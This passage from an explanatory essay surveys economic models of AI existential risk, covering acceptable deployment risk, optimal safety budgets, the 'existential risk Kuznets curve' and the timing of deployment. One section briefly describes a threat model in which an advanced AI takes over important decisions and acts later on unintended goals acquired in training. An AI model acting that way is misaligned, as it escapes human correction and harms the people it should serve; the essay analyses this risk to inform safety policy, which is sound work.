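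The fixed birth rate also makes a 10 percent chance of extinction exactly as bad in Jones's model as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, an equivalence he admits many people reject. It holds if a population reduced by a tenth stays a tenth smaller for ever. In reality, survivors can have more children and restore the population, which is impossible after extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives this as a reason why people may accept risks to their own lives that humanity should not accept for itself. If this argument is right, Jones's cutoffs for life-extending AI are too high, by an amount that depends on how much people not yet born should count.

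*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a 2024 blog post by the pseudonymous harsimony, models overall population growth, because an AI that can double lifespans can presumably change birth rates too. The acceptable risk then rises linearly with that growth. If AI raises growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent. If each additional person adds less value than the last, it falls to 36 percent in one version and 8 percent in a more cautious one. The 36 percent figure deserves little weight because harsimony sets the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the people now alive add nothing to welfare.

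The post also warns that a society that keeps using such cutoffs is sure to destroy itself, but this is true only if welfare can grow without limit, as it can when faster population growth always counts as better. At the cutoff, the chance of survival equals welfare without the technology divided by welfare with it. Over a series of gambles, each taken at its cutoff, the intermediate terms cancel, so the overall chance of survival is the first level of welfare divided by the last. In Jones's baseline with a gamma of 2, welfare can rise from 325 to at most 700, its level with infinite consumption and no deaths, so the chance of survival never falls below 46 percent.

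### What follows for waiting

Neither model lets the planner wait and deploy later, but that option is simple to add to the second. With a deployment risk of 5 percent and a gamma of 2, a year of ordinary life is worth 6 today, while a year after deploying the singularity has an expected value of 6.65 (95 percent of 7). Each year of waiting is therefore a loss at first. But ordinary growth raises the value of a year of ordinary life, which passes 6.65 once consumption has nearly tripled. From then on, each year of waiting is a gain, so the planner should keep waiting for ever.

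Expected welfare thus falls and then rises as deployment is delayed, so the planner should deploy either now or never. In this example the planner should deploy now, because the deployment risk of 5 percent is below the cutoff of 7.1 percent. If the risk were 10 percent, the planner should never deploy.

As society gets richer, the case for using the technology only weakens. With a gamma of 2, the cutoff for a singularity is 1/(14c), so it halves each time consumption doubles. If a planner did not deploy the 5 percent technology today, then after about 18 years of ordinary growth it would be better to reject it for good. In the first model, too, the AI is most worth its danger while society is poor. After about 23 years of growth at 2 percent, consumption would pass the level at which a planner with a gamma of 2 switches the AI off, so the planner would never start an AI that arrived then.

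For an AI that halves mortality, the rising stakes hardly matter. As consumption grows, the highest acceptable risk falls from about 30 percent and levels off near 25 percent, because the years of life that the AI adds keep their value however rich people are. A planner who would deploy it today at a risk of 20 percent would also deploy it in a century, so waiting until then would lose a century of longer lives.

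So a planner who expects the danger to stay the same has no reason to wait and then deploy. Jones says that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk, and that his calculations apply once it no longer can. For a singularity that doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff for acceptable risk falls by about 2 percent a year with a gamma of 2, and by about 4 percent a year with a gamma of 3. A technology the planner refuses today can become acceptable only if safety work reduces the deployment risk faster than the cutoff falls.

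## How much to spend on safety at today's income

The planner in *The AI Dilemma* can use a dangerous AI or refuse it, but cannot make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones instead assumes that AI will arrive regardless, and that the only choice is how much to spend on lowering the chance that it kills everyone.

### From the value of a life to a budget

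If a statistical life is worth $10 million, as before, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, because the payment protects all of the roughly 40 years a person has left. If the danger will come once in the next 10 to 20 years, people can spread the payment over that time. Jones puts the yearly amount at 5 to 10 percent of income.

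That is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk. If money removes only part of it, they should pay less. The 1 percent is meant to be cautious. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari warns in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that the framing of such questions can bias the answers.

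### The model

Jones models one representative person who cares only about their own life, so future generations count for nothing in the main case. For T years, this person gives a share s of income to safety and consumes the rest. The catastrophe then either happens, with probability p(s), or never does, and survivors consume their whole income from then on. The person chooses s to maximise

u(c) + (1 − p(s))·β·V,

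where V is the utility of the rest of life and β discounts it. Spending lowers the risk according to a formula that can be written as

p(s) = p₀·[(1 − φ) + φ·(1 − ξ)^(Ts)].

Here p₀ is the risk without spending, and φ is the share of it that money can remove. Ts is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year of GDP would remove. In the central case p₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5 percent.

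At the best s, the last dollar given to safety costs as much welfare as it protects. Jones rearranges this first-order condition into

s/(1 − s) = η·p·L,

where η is the percentage by which 1 percent more spending lowers the risk, and L is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With a life worth $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year (a newer figure than the $40,000 behind the v of 6 used earlier), L is about 180. Jones thinks η is at least 0.01. With a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

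The full solution uses a gamma of 2 and a discount rate of 1 percent a year. It also lowers L to about 120, since a 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the danger arrives.

| Case | Best share of GDP, each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
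| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because nobody knows the parameters, Jones also solves the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and T from 5 to 20 years. The best spending on safety averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. Counting one future generation raises the average to 18.4 percent. If future people again have no weight but the starting risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average is 20.7 percent.

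In a third of the runs of the main simulation, the best amount is zero. This happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety, which Jones approximates as

ξ·T·(willingness to pay) < 1.

Willingness to pay here means the value of removing all the removable risk. In the central case, that is 0.5 percent of 120 years of GDP, or 0.6 years. The left side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money were five times less effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

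### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

These percentages are too high because the model mixes one-year and ten-year units. It counts the safety benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. Solving the equation with life valued in single years of consumption, and spending measured as a share of a ten-year period, reproduces Jones's 15.8 percent exactly.

The mismatch is easy to check without the equation. In his August 2025 slides, Jones says that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent in the central case. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. Similarly, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, while Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP.

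If the cost of safety spending is counted in all ten years, T drops out of the test for zero spending. The left side falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget in the central case is zero. By a rough calculation, about four in five of the simulated runs would also give zero. If one future generation counts, the best budget in the central case is about 3 percent of GDP. The first-order condition's estimate falls from 1.8 percent to about 0.2 percent of GDP a year, or about $50 billion for the United States. The August slides repeat the original percentages, and the abstract of Jones's published chapter still says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

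The argument for spending $100 billion on safety is stronger than the argument for spending 16 percent of GDP. With 340 million Americans and $10 million a life, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $34 trillion. A budget of $100 billion, which Jones describes in his slides as straightforward to justify, therefore pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 1 in 34,000, for instance from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. Jones's formula implies that it would achieve less than half of that reduction. But he calibrates the formula by guessing what a whole year's GDP, about $30 trillion, would achieve. A budget of $100 billion could go to the best projects in a neglected field, which probably achieve much more per dollar than the average project in a programme that large. The case for the smaller budget therefore depends on a guess about what the best projects would achieve.

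### Covid-19 and asteroids as benchmarks

Jones supports his estimate with the example of Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. He argues that a similar sacrifice could make sense if AI is at least as dangerous. Most of that 4 percent was output lost because people stayed at home, so it resembles the cost of slowing a technology more than a research budget.

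Jones notes that the analogy is imperfect because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. What people would have been willing to pay to avoid the pandemic is a better guide. He reports that Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and Covid-19 Deaths*, used an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent and found that society would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid it. That is about 64 years of consumption per life, far below the 180 in the AI model, probably because Covid-19 killed mainly older people, whereas an extinction would kill people of all ages.

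Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, objects that staying at home mostly protects the person who does it, while money spent on preventing extinction protects every country, including those that pay nothing. She instead uses asteroids as the comparison, since they also threaten everyone. She estimates that American planetary defence has cost at most $3 billion and lowered the ten-year risk to the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000. On those figures, the government acted as if an American life were worth $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses once ten years have passed.

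That could mean that people value humanity's survival less than the sum of individual lives, that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or that governments hope others will pay. Only the first explanation would make Jones's benchmark wrong, because the other two would just explain why actual spending falls short of it.

### Ordinary government accounting

Shulman and Thornley (2025), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from specific measures instead of a formula. They propose a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing under $400 billion. It includes vaccine prototypes, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control work, and research on AI safety and governance. They judge that it would lower the chance, over the decade, of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage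 points, from about 1.85 percent.

The rest of the calculation follows the method that agencies use for road safety. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if every death came at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to people already alive, so the programme passes the test even if only their benefit is counted.

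Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.06 points.

They base the 0.1 points only on the judgement that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. We can also infer little about AI in particular from the sum, because AI receives at most $10 billion of the $400 billion. Most of the money goes to biosecurity, where we have some idea of what works from earlier outbreaks.

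### What the world spends now

Shulman and Thornley's estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI is out of date. The 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the main philanthropic funders, lists roughly $550 million in donations for 2025 and about $1.8 billion in expected donations for 2026. A single funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Many entries are best guesses, some money may be counted twice when it passes between funders, and the list excludes government spending and AI companies' own safety work.

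The companies publish no comparable figures. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026) reports an outside estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies say the estimate is too low. If each of the 373 cost $2 million a year in pay and computing, they would add about $750 million a year.

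Together these sums total about $2.5 billion, or less than 0.01 percent of American GDP. That is more than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley's programme sets aside for AI, but a small fraction of Jones's $100 billion. Spending another $2 billion would be worthwhile, counting only the benefits to Americans, if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 1.7 million. Most people who take the risk seriously would expect it to do at least that, so the conclusion that safety is underfunded is much better supported than any particular estimate of the share of GDP to spend.

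### What a dollar buys

The estimates differ so much because they are based on very different assumptions about how much each dollar reduces risk. The table shows how much $100 billion of spending would reduce an average American's risk of death under each assumption.

| Assumption | Fall in risk, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Jones's central case, first $100 billion | 0.001 |
| Needed to break even at $10 million a life | 0.003 |
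| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.014 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 0.07 |

The highest figure is about sixty times the lowest, and none of the figures comes from data. Chevalier points out that engineers can define and test asteroid-deflection technology, as NASA did in 2022, but nobody has a comparably clear technology for making AI safe.

Early results would not settle how much to spend either, because returns fall as spending grows. A good return on the first billion dollars is little evidence of a good return on the hundredth. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping and a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1 percent. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

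### From a safety budget to a delay

A large safety budget is compatible with deploying at once. With a gamma of 2, the planner in *The AI Dilemma* accepts a deployment risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year. The risk in Jones's central case is 1 percent without any safety spending, which is well under that cutoff. Safety research can still be worth buying at that level of risk, even though the planner would deploy without it.

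Delay becomes attractive if even the best feasible spending leaves the risk above the cutoff. Suppose the starting risk is 20 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. The same planner would refuse the remaining risk of at least 10 percent even in exchange for infinite consumption, for which the cutoff is 7.1 percent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) gives a similar example, in which extra computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent. The planner would refuse a 14 percent risk too, unless the AI also halved mortality, which would raise the cutoff to about 30 percent. But waiting helps only if the share of risk that spending can remove grows in the meantime, for instance because researchers discover methods that no amount of money can buy today. If that share never grows, the planner should give up the technology.

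Delay can also be worthwhile if safety work takes time no matter how much is spent on it. Jones's formula excludes this possibility because it makes risk depend only on total spending, so a year's GDP spent in one month reduces risk as much as the same sum spread over ten years. When the danger arrives in 20 years instead of 5, the remaining risk falls from 0.78 to 0.62 percent only because society has longer to spend. If each experiment has to build on the results of the last, an extra year could reduce risk more than an extra $100 billion, but neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley estimate how much risk a year removes.

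In practice, spending on safety and delaying AI overlap. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how AI develops, and Jones's slides list slowing down among the possible safety strategies. The main drawback of slowing down is that AI's benefits arrive later, a loss that a research budget does not include.

The optimal safety budget can also be small when deployment is dangerous. If nothing can reduce the risk, φ is zero and the best safety budget is zero, whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. At 50 percent, the planner with a gamma of 2 would spend nothing on safety and refuse to deploy.

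## How safety effort changes as a society grows richer

The safety budgets in the previous section apply to a society at today's income. A growing society must decide again every year how much to spend on safety, with more money and usually more dangerous technology. In one of the models below, the planner spends nothing on safety for a century and then gives up more consumption every year, until safety takes most of what the economy could produce.

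### Scientists for consumption and scientists for safety

*Life and Growth*, which Jones published in 2016, opens with the game of Russian roulette mentioned earlier. Each round of research raises consumption by a proportion g, but with probability π it kills the people who would have enjoyed the gain. They should carry on as long as

g > v · π/(1 − π),

where v is the relative value of life. If a round takes a year and raises consumption by 2 percent, a v of 6 justifies a risk of up to 0.33 percent. With a gamma of 2, v reaches 13 once consumption has doubled, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 0.15 percent. If v keeps rising, research eventually stops, because this version offers no other way to be safe.

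The fuller model, described here from a 2013 draft, adds one. People work either in a consumption sector or in a life-saving sector, which makes things like drugs, seatbelts and pollution scrubbers. Within each sector, some people produce goods and others are scientists who look for new ideas. One percent more life-saving goods per person lowers the death rate by β percent. Jones shows that the best division of workers satisfies

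workers in life-saving / workers in consumption = β · δ · L,

where δ is the death rate and L is the value of a life in years of consumption. The division of scientists depends on the same product of δ and L. Jones's later rule for the AI safety budget has this form too, with the risk from AI in place of the death rate.

As a society grows richer, the value of each life, L, rises, but the death rate, δ, falls, leaving fewer deaths to prevent. If both sectors grow at the same rate, each percent of growth raises L by γ − 1 percent and lowers δ by β percent. The share of workers in life-saving therefore rises if γ is greater than 1 + β, and eventually almost everyone works on safety. If γ is less than 1 + β, the share shrinks towards zero, but mortality still falls because life-saving goods work so well that a shrinking share of workers is enough.

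The shift towards safety slows consumption growth but does not stop it. Suppose the population grows by 1 percent a year, consumption per person could grow by 2 percent, gamma is 2 and β is 0.25. By Jones's formula, consumption then grows by about 0.9 percent a year in the long run, while life-saving goods grow by 2 percent. GDP per person, which counts both, also grows by 2 percent, so a society could make this shift without slowing its GDP growth.

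To estimate β, Jones compares American death rates, which fell by 1.2 percent a year between 1960 and 2007, with health spending, which rose by 4.1 percent a year. The ratio is 0.29, probably an overestimate because other factors also lowered mortality. With that value, safety takes a growing share of effort if γ is above about 1.3. Research on asset prices and labour supply often puts γ at 1.5 or more, though some studies of saving put it below 1. Most estimates based on what people pay for their own safety are also below 1.3.

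Research has shifted toward health, as a high gamma predicts. Health's share of American research and development rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, and in a group of eight rich countries it rose from 9 percent in 1991 to 16 percent in 2006. Medical equipment and drugs accounted for 4 percent of American patents in 1963 and more than 13 percent in 1999. Jones admits that health research may have followed health spending, which could have risen for other reasons. The category also includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads. These trends are even weaker evidence about extinction risk, because people can't buy individual protection from extinction the way they can buy medical care.

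### When consumption adds to the danger

In Jones's fuller model, producing more consumption goods never kills anyone. Aschenbrenner, in a 2019 draft of the paper he released in 2020, keeps the two sectors but replaces ordinary mortality with the hazard rate of an existential catastrophe:

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β).

Here C is total consumption, H is total safety goods, and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. Aschenbrenner uses totals because the danger of climate change, for example, depends on the world's total emissions rather than emissions per person.

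If society keeps the same share of people in each sector, the hazard grows at (ε − β) times the economy's growth rate. Suppose the economy grows by 3 percent a year. If ε exceeds β by 0.2, the hazard rises by 0.6 percent a year and catastrophe is certain. If β exceeds ε by 0.2, the hazard falls by 0.6 percent a year, and society may survive without ever raising the share it gives to safety.

A planner can do better by moving people between the sectors. When ε is somewhat greater than β, Aschenbrenner finds that the hazard can rise at first and then fall as society grows richer and the planner moves scientists and workers into safety. He calls the stretch around the peak a "time of perils", borrowing an idea from Carl Sagan. During this period, society can already destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on avoiding it. If ε is much greater than β and the returns to research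 diminish quickly, no division of people between the sectors prevents an eventual catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner's representative person is selfish and impatient, and moves resources into safety only because their own life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. The planner therefore does not need to care about distant generations to make this shift.

### How much consumption to give up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) replace the scientists with a simpler choice. Technology, A, improves by itself at a constant rate g, and society could consume the full amount A. It actually consumes a share x of that amount, so

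C = A·x.

The rest, 1 − x, is what society gives up for safety. It includes spending on measures such as pandemic detection and the income lost by banning dangerous production methods. A delay in deploying a risky technology would also count as a lower x.

The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β,

where β now measures how strongly the hazard responds to x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make three assumptions about the exponents. They take α to be positive, so that better technology is more dangerous if policy stays the same. They also take β to be greater than α, so that a society can become safer by holding its consumption constant and putting all further gains into safety. With an α of 1 and a β of 2, for example, doubling A while halving x halves the hazard. Finally, β is greater than 1, which means that each further sacrifice buys less safety than the last.

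Suppose the planner reduces x by 1 percent. The loss of utility is 1 percent of C·u′(C), which equals C^(1−γ). The hazard falls by β percent, which is worth β percent of δ·V, where V is the expected discounted welfare of the whole future. The planner should keep reducing x until the two are equal:

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · V.

Dividing both sides by C^(1−γ) gives β·δ·L = 1, where L is now the value of the future in years of consumption. Jones's product here determines when to start making sacrifices. As long as β·δ·L is below 1 at x = 1, even the first sacrifice loses more than it gains.

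With x at 1, consumption equals A, and the planner gives up nothing as long as

A^(−(α+γ−1)) ≥ β · δ̄ · V.

The left side shrinks as technology improves, provided that α + γ is greater than 1. The right side grows, because a society with better technology has a better future to lose. The two sides therefore meet at a single date, t*. Before t* the best x is 1, and the hazard rises at a rate of α·g. After t* the planner chooses

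x = (β · δ̄ · A^(α+γ−1) · V)^(−1/(β+γ−1)),

which falls as A and V rise. If gamma is above 1, the hazard also falls from then on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting hump the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop.

### The curve in numbers

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with a gamma of 1.5, discount and growth rates of 2 percent, an α of 1 and a β of 2. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is 2024. They set the hazard in that year at about 0.1 percent, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, and v at 4. Solving their equations gives the following path.

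| | 1949 | 2024 | About 2049 | About 2149 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption (2024 = 1) | 0.22 | 1 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Share of possible consumption given up | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Hazard rate per year | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.11% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner picked α, β and δ̄ partly to put the turning point near year 100, where it would be easy to see on a graph, so the date of around 2049 is not a forecast.

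In the long run, x falls by 1.2 percent a year, consumption grows by 0.8 percent and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent, so the hazard takes about 170 years to halve. The chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent, counted from 2024. More than 90 percent of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the turning point, when the planner is already making large sacrifices.

If society held consumption at its 2024 level and put all later gains into safety, the hazard would fall by 2 percent a year from the start, and the chance of survival would be about 95 percent rather than 65 percent. The planner rejects this option because it would lower discounted welfare by about 7 percent. At a discount rate of 2 percent, most of the extra survival comes too late to make up for the lost consumption.

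### Why survival requires a gamma above 1

After t*, the planner's condition fixes the hazard at

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β·V).

If gamma is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so V levels off. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, so C^(1−γ) shrinks exponentially, and the hazard shrinks with it. The cumulative risk is then finite, so society has a chance of surviving forever.

With log utility, the numerator is always 1, while V grows in proportion to time. The hazard also falls, but only as 1/t, which is not fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. With the simulation's other numbers, the chance of survival eventually halves each time the society's age doubles. If gamma is below 1, V grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a constant level. For a gamma of 0.5, that level is 0.5 percent a year, which halves the chance of survival about every 140 years.

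In these last two cases the planner could still keep society alive, because β is greater than α and holding consumption constant would make the hazard vanish. The planner chooses not to because further consumption remains worth the danger however rich society becomes. The outcome therefore depends on gamma. Most studies of what people pay for their own safety imply a gamma near or below 1, and a planner with those preferences would end in catastrophe even while following the best plan at every step.

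### Growth first, safety later

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the model mainly to study faster and slower technological progress, but it also bears on whether safety should come before deployment. For the first hundred years of the simulation, society is so poor that the planner adopts every risky technology as it arrives and gives up nothing for safety. "Safety is a luxury", they write. It would be a mistake for such a society to delay deployment until safety work caught up, even though its planner knows exactly how dangerous the technology is.

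In 2024, giving up 1 percent of consumption would have lowered that year's hazard by 2 percent, from about 0.108 to 0.105 percent. The whole future is worth about 210 years of consumption, so β·δ·L is about 0.45, and the consumption given up would have been worth more than twice the safety gained.

This conclusion assumes that the first sacrifice of consumption buys only a moderate amount of safety. If 0.1 percent of consumption could remove a tenth of the hazard, the measure would be worth more than twenty times its cost in 2024. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the long period of doing nothing comes from the shape of their hazard function near x = 1. If the first dollar were extremely effective, the planner would spend something from the beginning, though the hazard could still rise for a while. The long-run path would be the same.

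In the two-sector models, the death rate or hazard becomes infinite when society has no safety goods, so the first dollar spent on safety is extremely effective and the planner always spends something. The models therefore agree only on the weaker claim that a poor society may rightly accept dangers that a richer one would pay to remove. Real societies probably do have cheap measures available, as Shulman and Thornley's list of vaccine prototypes and wastewater monitoring suggests.

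Doing nothing is also right only while the danger is small. At 2024 income, the planner in the simulation starts making sacrifices for safety once the hazard exceeds roughly a quarter of a percent a year. Jones assumes a hazard of 1 percent for AI, about four times that threshold, so a planner facing it would put resources into safety at once. Neglecting safety for a hundred years is best for a society whose dangers grow slowly alongside its income, which describes the spread of fossil fuels much better than the arrival of a powerful new AI.

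### If technology drives the danger

The philosopher David Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument for a time of perils, according to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, but he rejects its central assumption that danger comes from consumption. The most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. A society could stop consuming more and still learn how to build a deadlier virus, so moving people out of the consumption sector might not make it safer.

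Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism. Its hazard depends directly on the level of technology, A, so technology is dangerous whatever society does with it, and wealth helps only by making people willing to give up more for protection. The curve also keeps its shape if some of the danger comes from how fast technology advances, as long as growth is steady and safety effort is effective enough to offset the extra danger.

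The reply answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but a version of the objection still applies. The newer model still needs β to be greater than α for a society to become safe while keeping its consumption constant. If α were 3 and β were 2, doubling technology while halving x would keep consumption constant but double the hazard, and only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α because the question of survival is otherwise already settled. That is a sensible reason to plan for this case, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

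### Exponents that may not stay constant

Both models describe all future technology with a few fixed exponents. Safety tools might be weak today and become much stronger later, for instance if advanced AI can find and repair dangerous flaws. An estimate from past data would then make catastrophe look inevitable when it was not. A new kind of weapon could make the same estimate far too optimistic. Society can also replace dangerous products with safer ones, which weakens the link between consumption and danger without reducing consumption.

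Even small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated chance of survival. If β is 1.2 instead of 2 and the rest of the simulation stays the same, the turning point moves back by about eighteen years and the hazard then falls by only about 0.1 percent a year. The chance of surviving from 2024 onward drops from 65 percent to about 14 percent. Researchers cannot distinguish a β of 1.2 from a β of 2 with any data on existential risk.

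Trammell and Aschenbrenner address part of this worry in an appendix that derives their main results without the specific formulas used here. Their model also does not rely on the permanent population growth that drives progress in Aschenbrenner's model. The wealth effect holds up best. If gamma is above 1, richer people will give up a larger share of consumption to survive. The date of the peak, its height and the chance of getting past it depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

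### When the danger is fixed before anyone pays to remove it

In the policy model, the planner can change x in any year, and the hazard responds immediately. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a danger that cannot be corrected this way. If an AI that does all economically valuable work better than people takes over the important decisions, people can no longer interfere with what it does, so its goals have to be compatible with human welfare before anyone builds it. Training may also produce goals that developers did not intend, and the AI might act on them only later, after it gains new information or abilities. Society may therefore become rich enough and worried enough to pay for safety only after spending can no longer reduce the risk.

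A defender of the policy model can reply that its planner knows the danger in advance. If the AI's goals become fixed on the day of deployment, the planner should count the whole risk on that day, even if the catastrophe would come twenty years later. That risk would far exceed a quarter of a percent, so the planner would act before deployment. This reply works for a planner with perfect foresight, but a real society that judges danger by what has gone wrong so far would leave x at 1 until after the decisive step.

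The policy model also leaves out preparation, because each year's sacrifice lowers only that year's hazard. But research on how to give an AI safe goals can accumulate. Safety ideas do so in Aschenbrenner's two-sector model, and keep lowering the hazard long after their discovery. A planner who can build up such knowledge has a reason to start while the hazard is still low. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, spending several years developing safety technology ahead of dangerous technology could be quite valuable.

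Rising income adds little to the case for delaying deployment. In the simulation, ten years of ordinary growth from 2024 raises the value of the future relative to consumption by only about an eighth. Ten years of research would matter far more to the decision than the extra wealth if it halved the deployment risk.

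## The best date to deploy when waiting lowers the risk

If research makes a technology less dangerous every year, the planner has to decide when to deploy it. Waiting another year lowers the risk but also postpones the benefits, while other dangers continue. The planner should deploy once the safety gained from another year of research is worth less than what is lost by waiting.

### A falling risk and a constant background hazard

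Damon Binder's 2021 model of this choice, which Houlden mentions as an alternative to Jones's approach, leaves out consumption. Its planner only wants to maximise the chance that humanity survives and successfully deploys a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If deployment succeeds, the AI permanently protects humanity from all other dangers, but if it fails, everyone dies. Before deployment, other dangers can cause extinction at a background hazard of d a year.

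Suppose the deployment risk p falls at a rate of L a year, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−Lt). (In the last two sections L was the value of a life; here it is the speed of safety progress.) The chance of a good outcome from deploying in year t is

e^(−dt) · (1 − p).

Waiting slightly longer lowers the first factor at the proportional rate d and raises the second at the rate L·p/(1 − p). The planner therefore waits as long as L·p is greater than d·(1 − p), and deploys when the risk has fallen to

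p* = d/(d + L).

With an L of 10 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent, p* is about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 10 percent, it takes 23 years to fall to p*, and other dangers have a 2.3 percent chance of destroying humanity in the meantime. Waiting gives a 96.7 percent chance of a good outcome, compared with 90 percent for deploying at once.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively low. Under the stopping rule, the speed of safety progress also matters. A deployment risk of 5 percent is large beside a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, but if L were only 1 percent, p* would be 9 percent and waiting would be a mistake. Gan derives a similar condition for pausing AI development,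 in which the knowledge a month adds, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, must exceed the hazard of pausing.

The planner in this model eventually deploys the technology, however dangerous it is. A constant background hazard makes extinction certain in the long run, so even a small chance of permanent safety is better than waiting forever. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a successful AI ends all other dangers.

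### Adding discounting and the value of ordinary life

The survival model gives the distant future full weight and ignores the lives people lead while they wait. The extension below adds discounting and present welfare. It is a new derivation, not a published result, and it makes these assumptions:

- The planner discounts future welfare at a rate r (the ρ of earlier formulas).
- People enjoy utility u in each year of waiting.
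- Successful deployment leads to a future with total value V, counted from the day of deployment, and V does not depend on the date.
- A failed deployment, like any other existential catastrophe, leaves a future worth zero.
- The planner knows p, d and L, and research costs nothing.

The net gain from waiting, per year, is then

u + L·p·V − (r + d)·(1 − p)·V.

The first term is the welfare of ordinary life during the wait. The second is the gain from a lower deployment risk. The third is what the planner loses because the better future comes later and might never come. Setting the sum to zero gives

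p* = (r + d − u/V)/(r + d + L).

Without discounting, and with a V so large that u/V is negligible, this is the survival rule again.

In one example, the discount rate is 2 percent, the background hazard is 0.1 percent, L is 10 percent and gamma is 2. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Successful deployment immediately raises it to 7 but leaves the background hazard unchanged, so V is 7/0.021, or about 333. At a deployment risk of 10 percent, postponing the better future by a year loses 6.3 units of welfare, but the extra year of ordinary life provides 6, so the net loss from delay is 0.3. That year's research gains 3.3, which is more than the loss, so the planner waits.

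At today's income, p* is 2.5 percent. If income has doubled by the time of the decision, u is 6.5 and p* is 1.2 percent.

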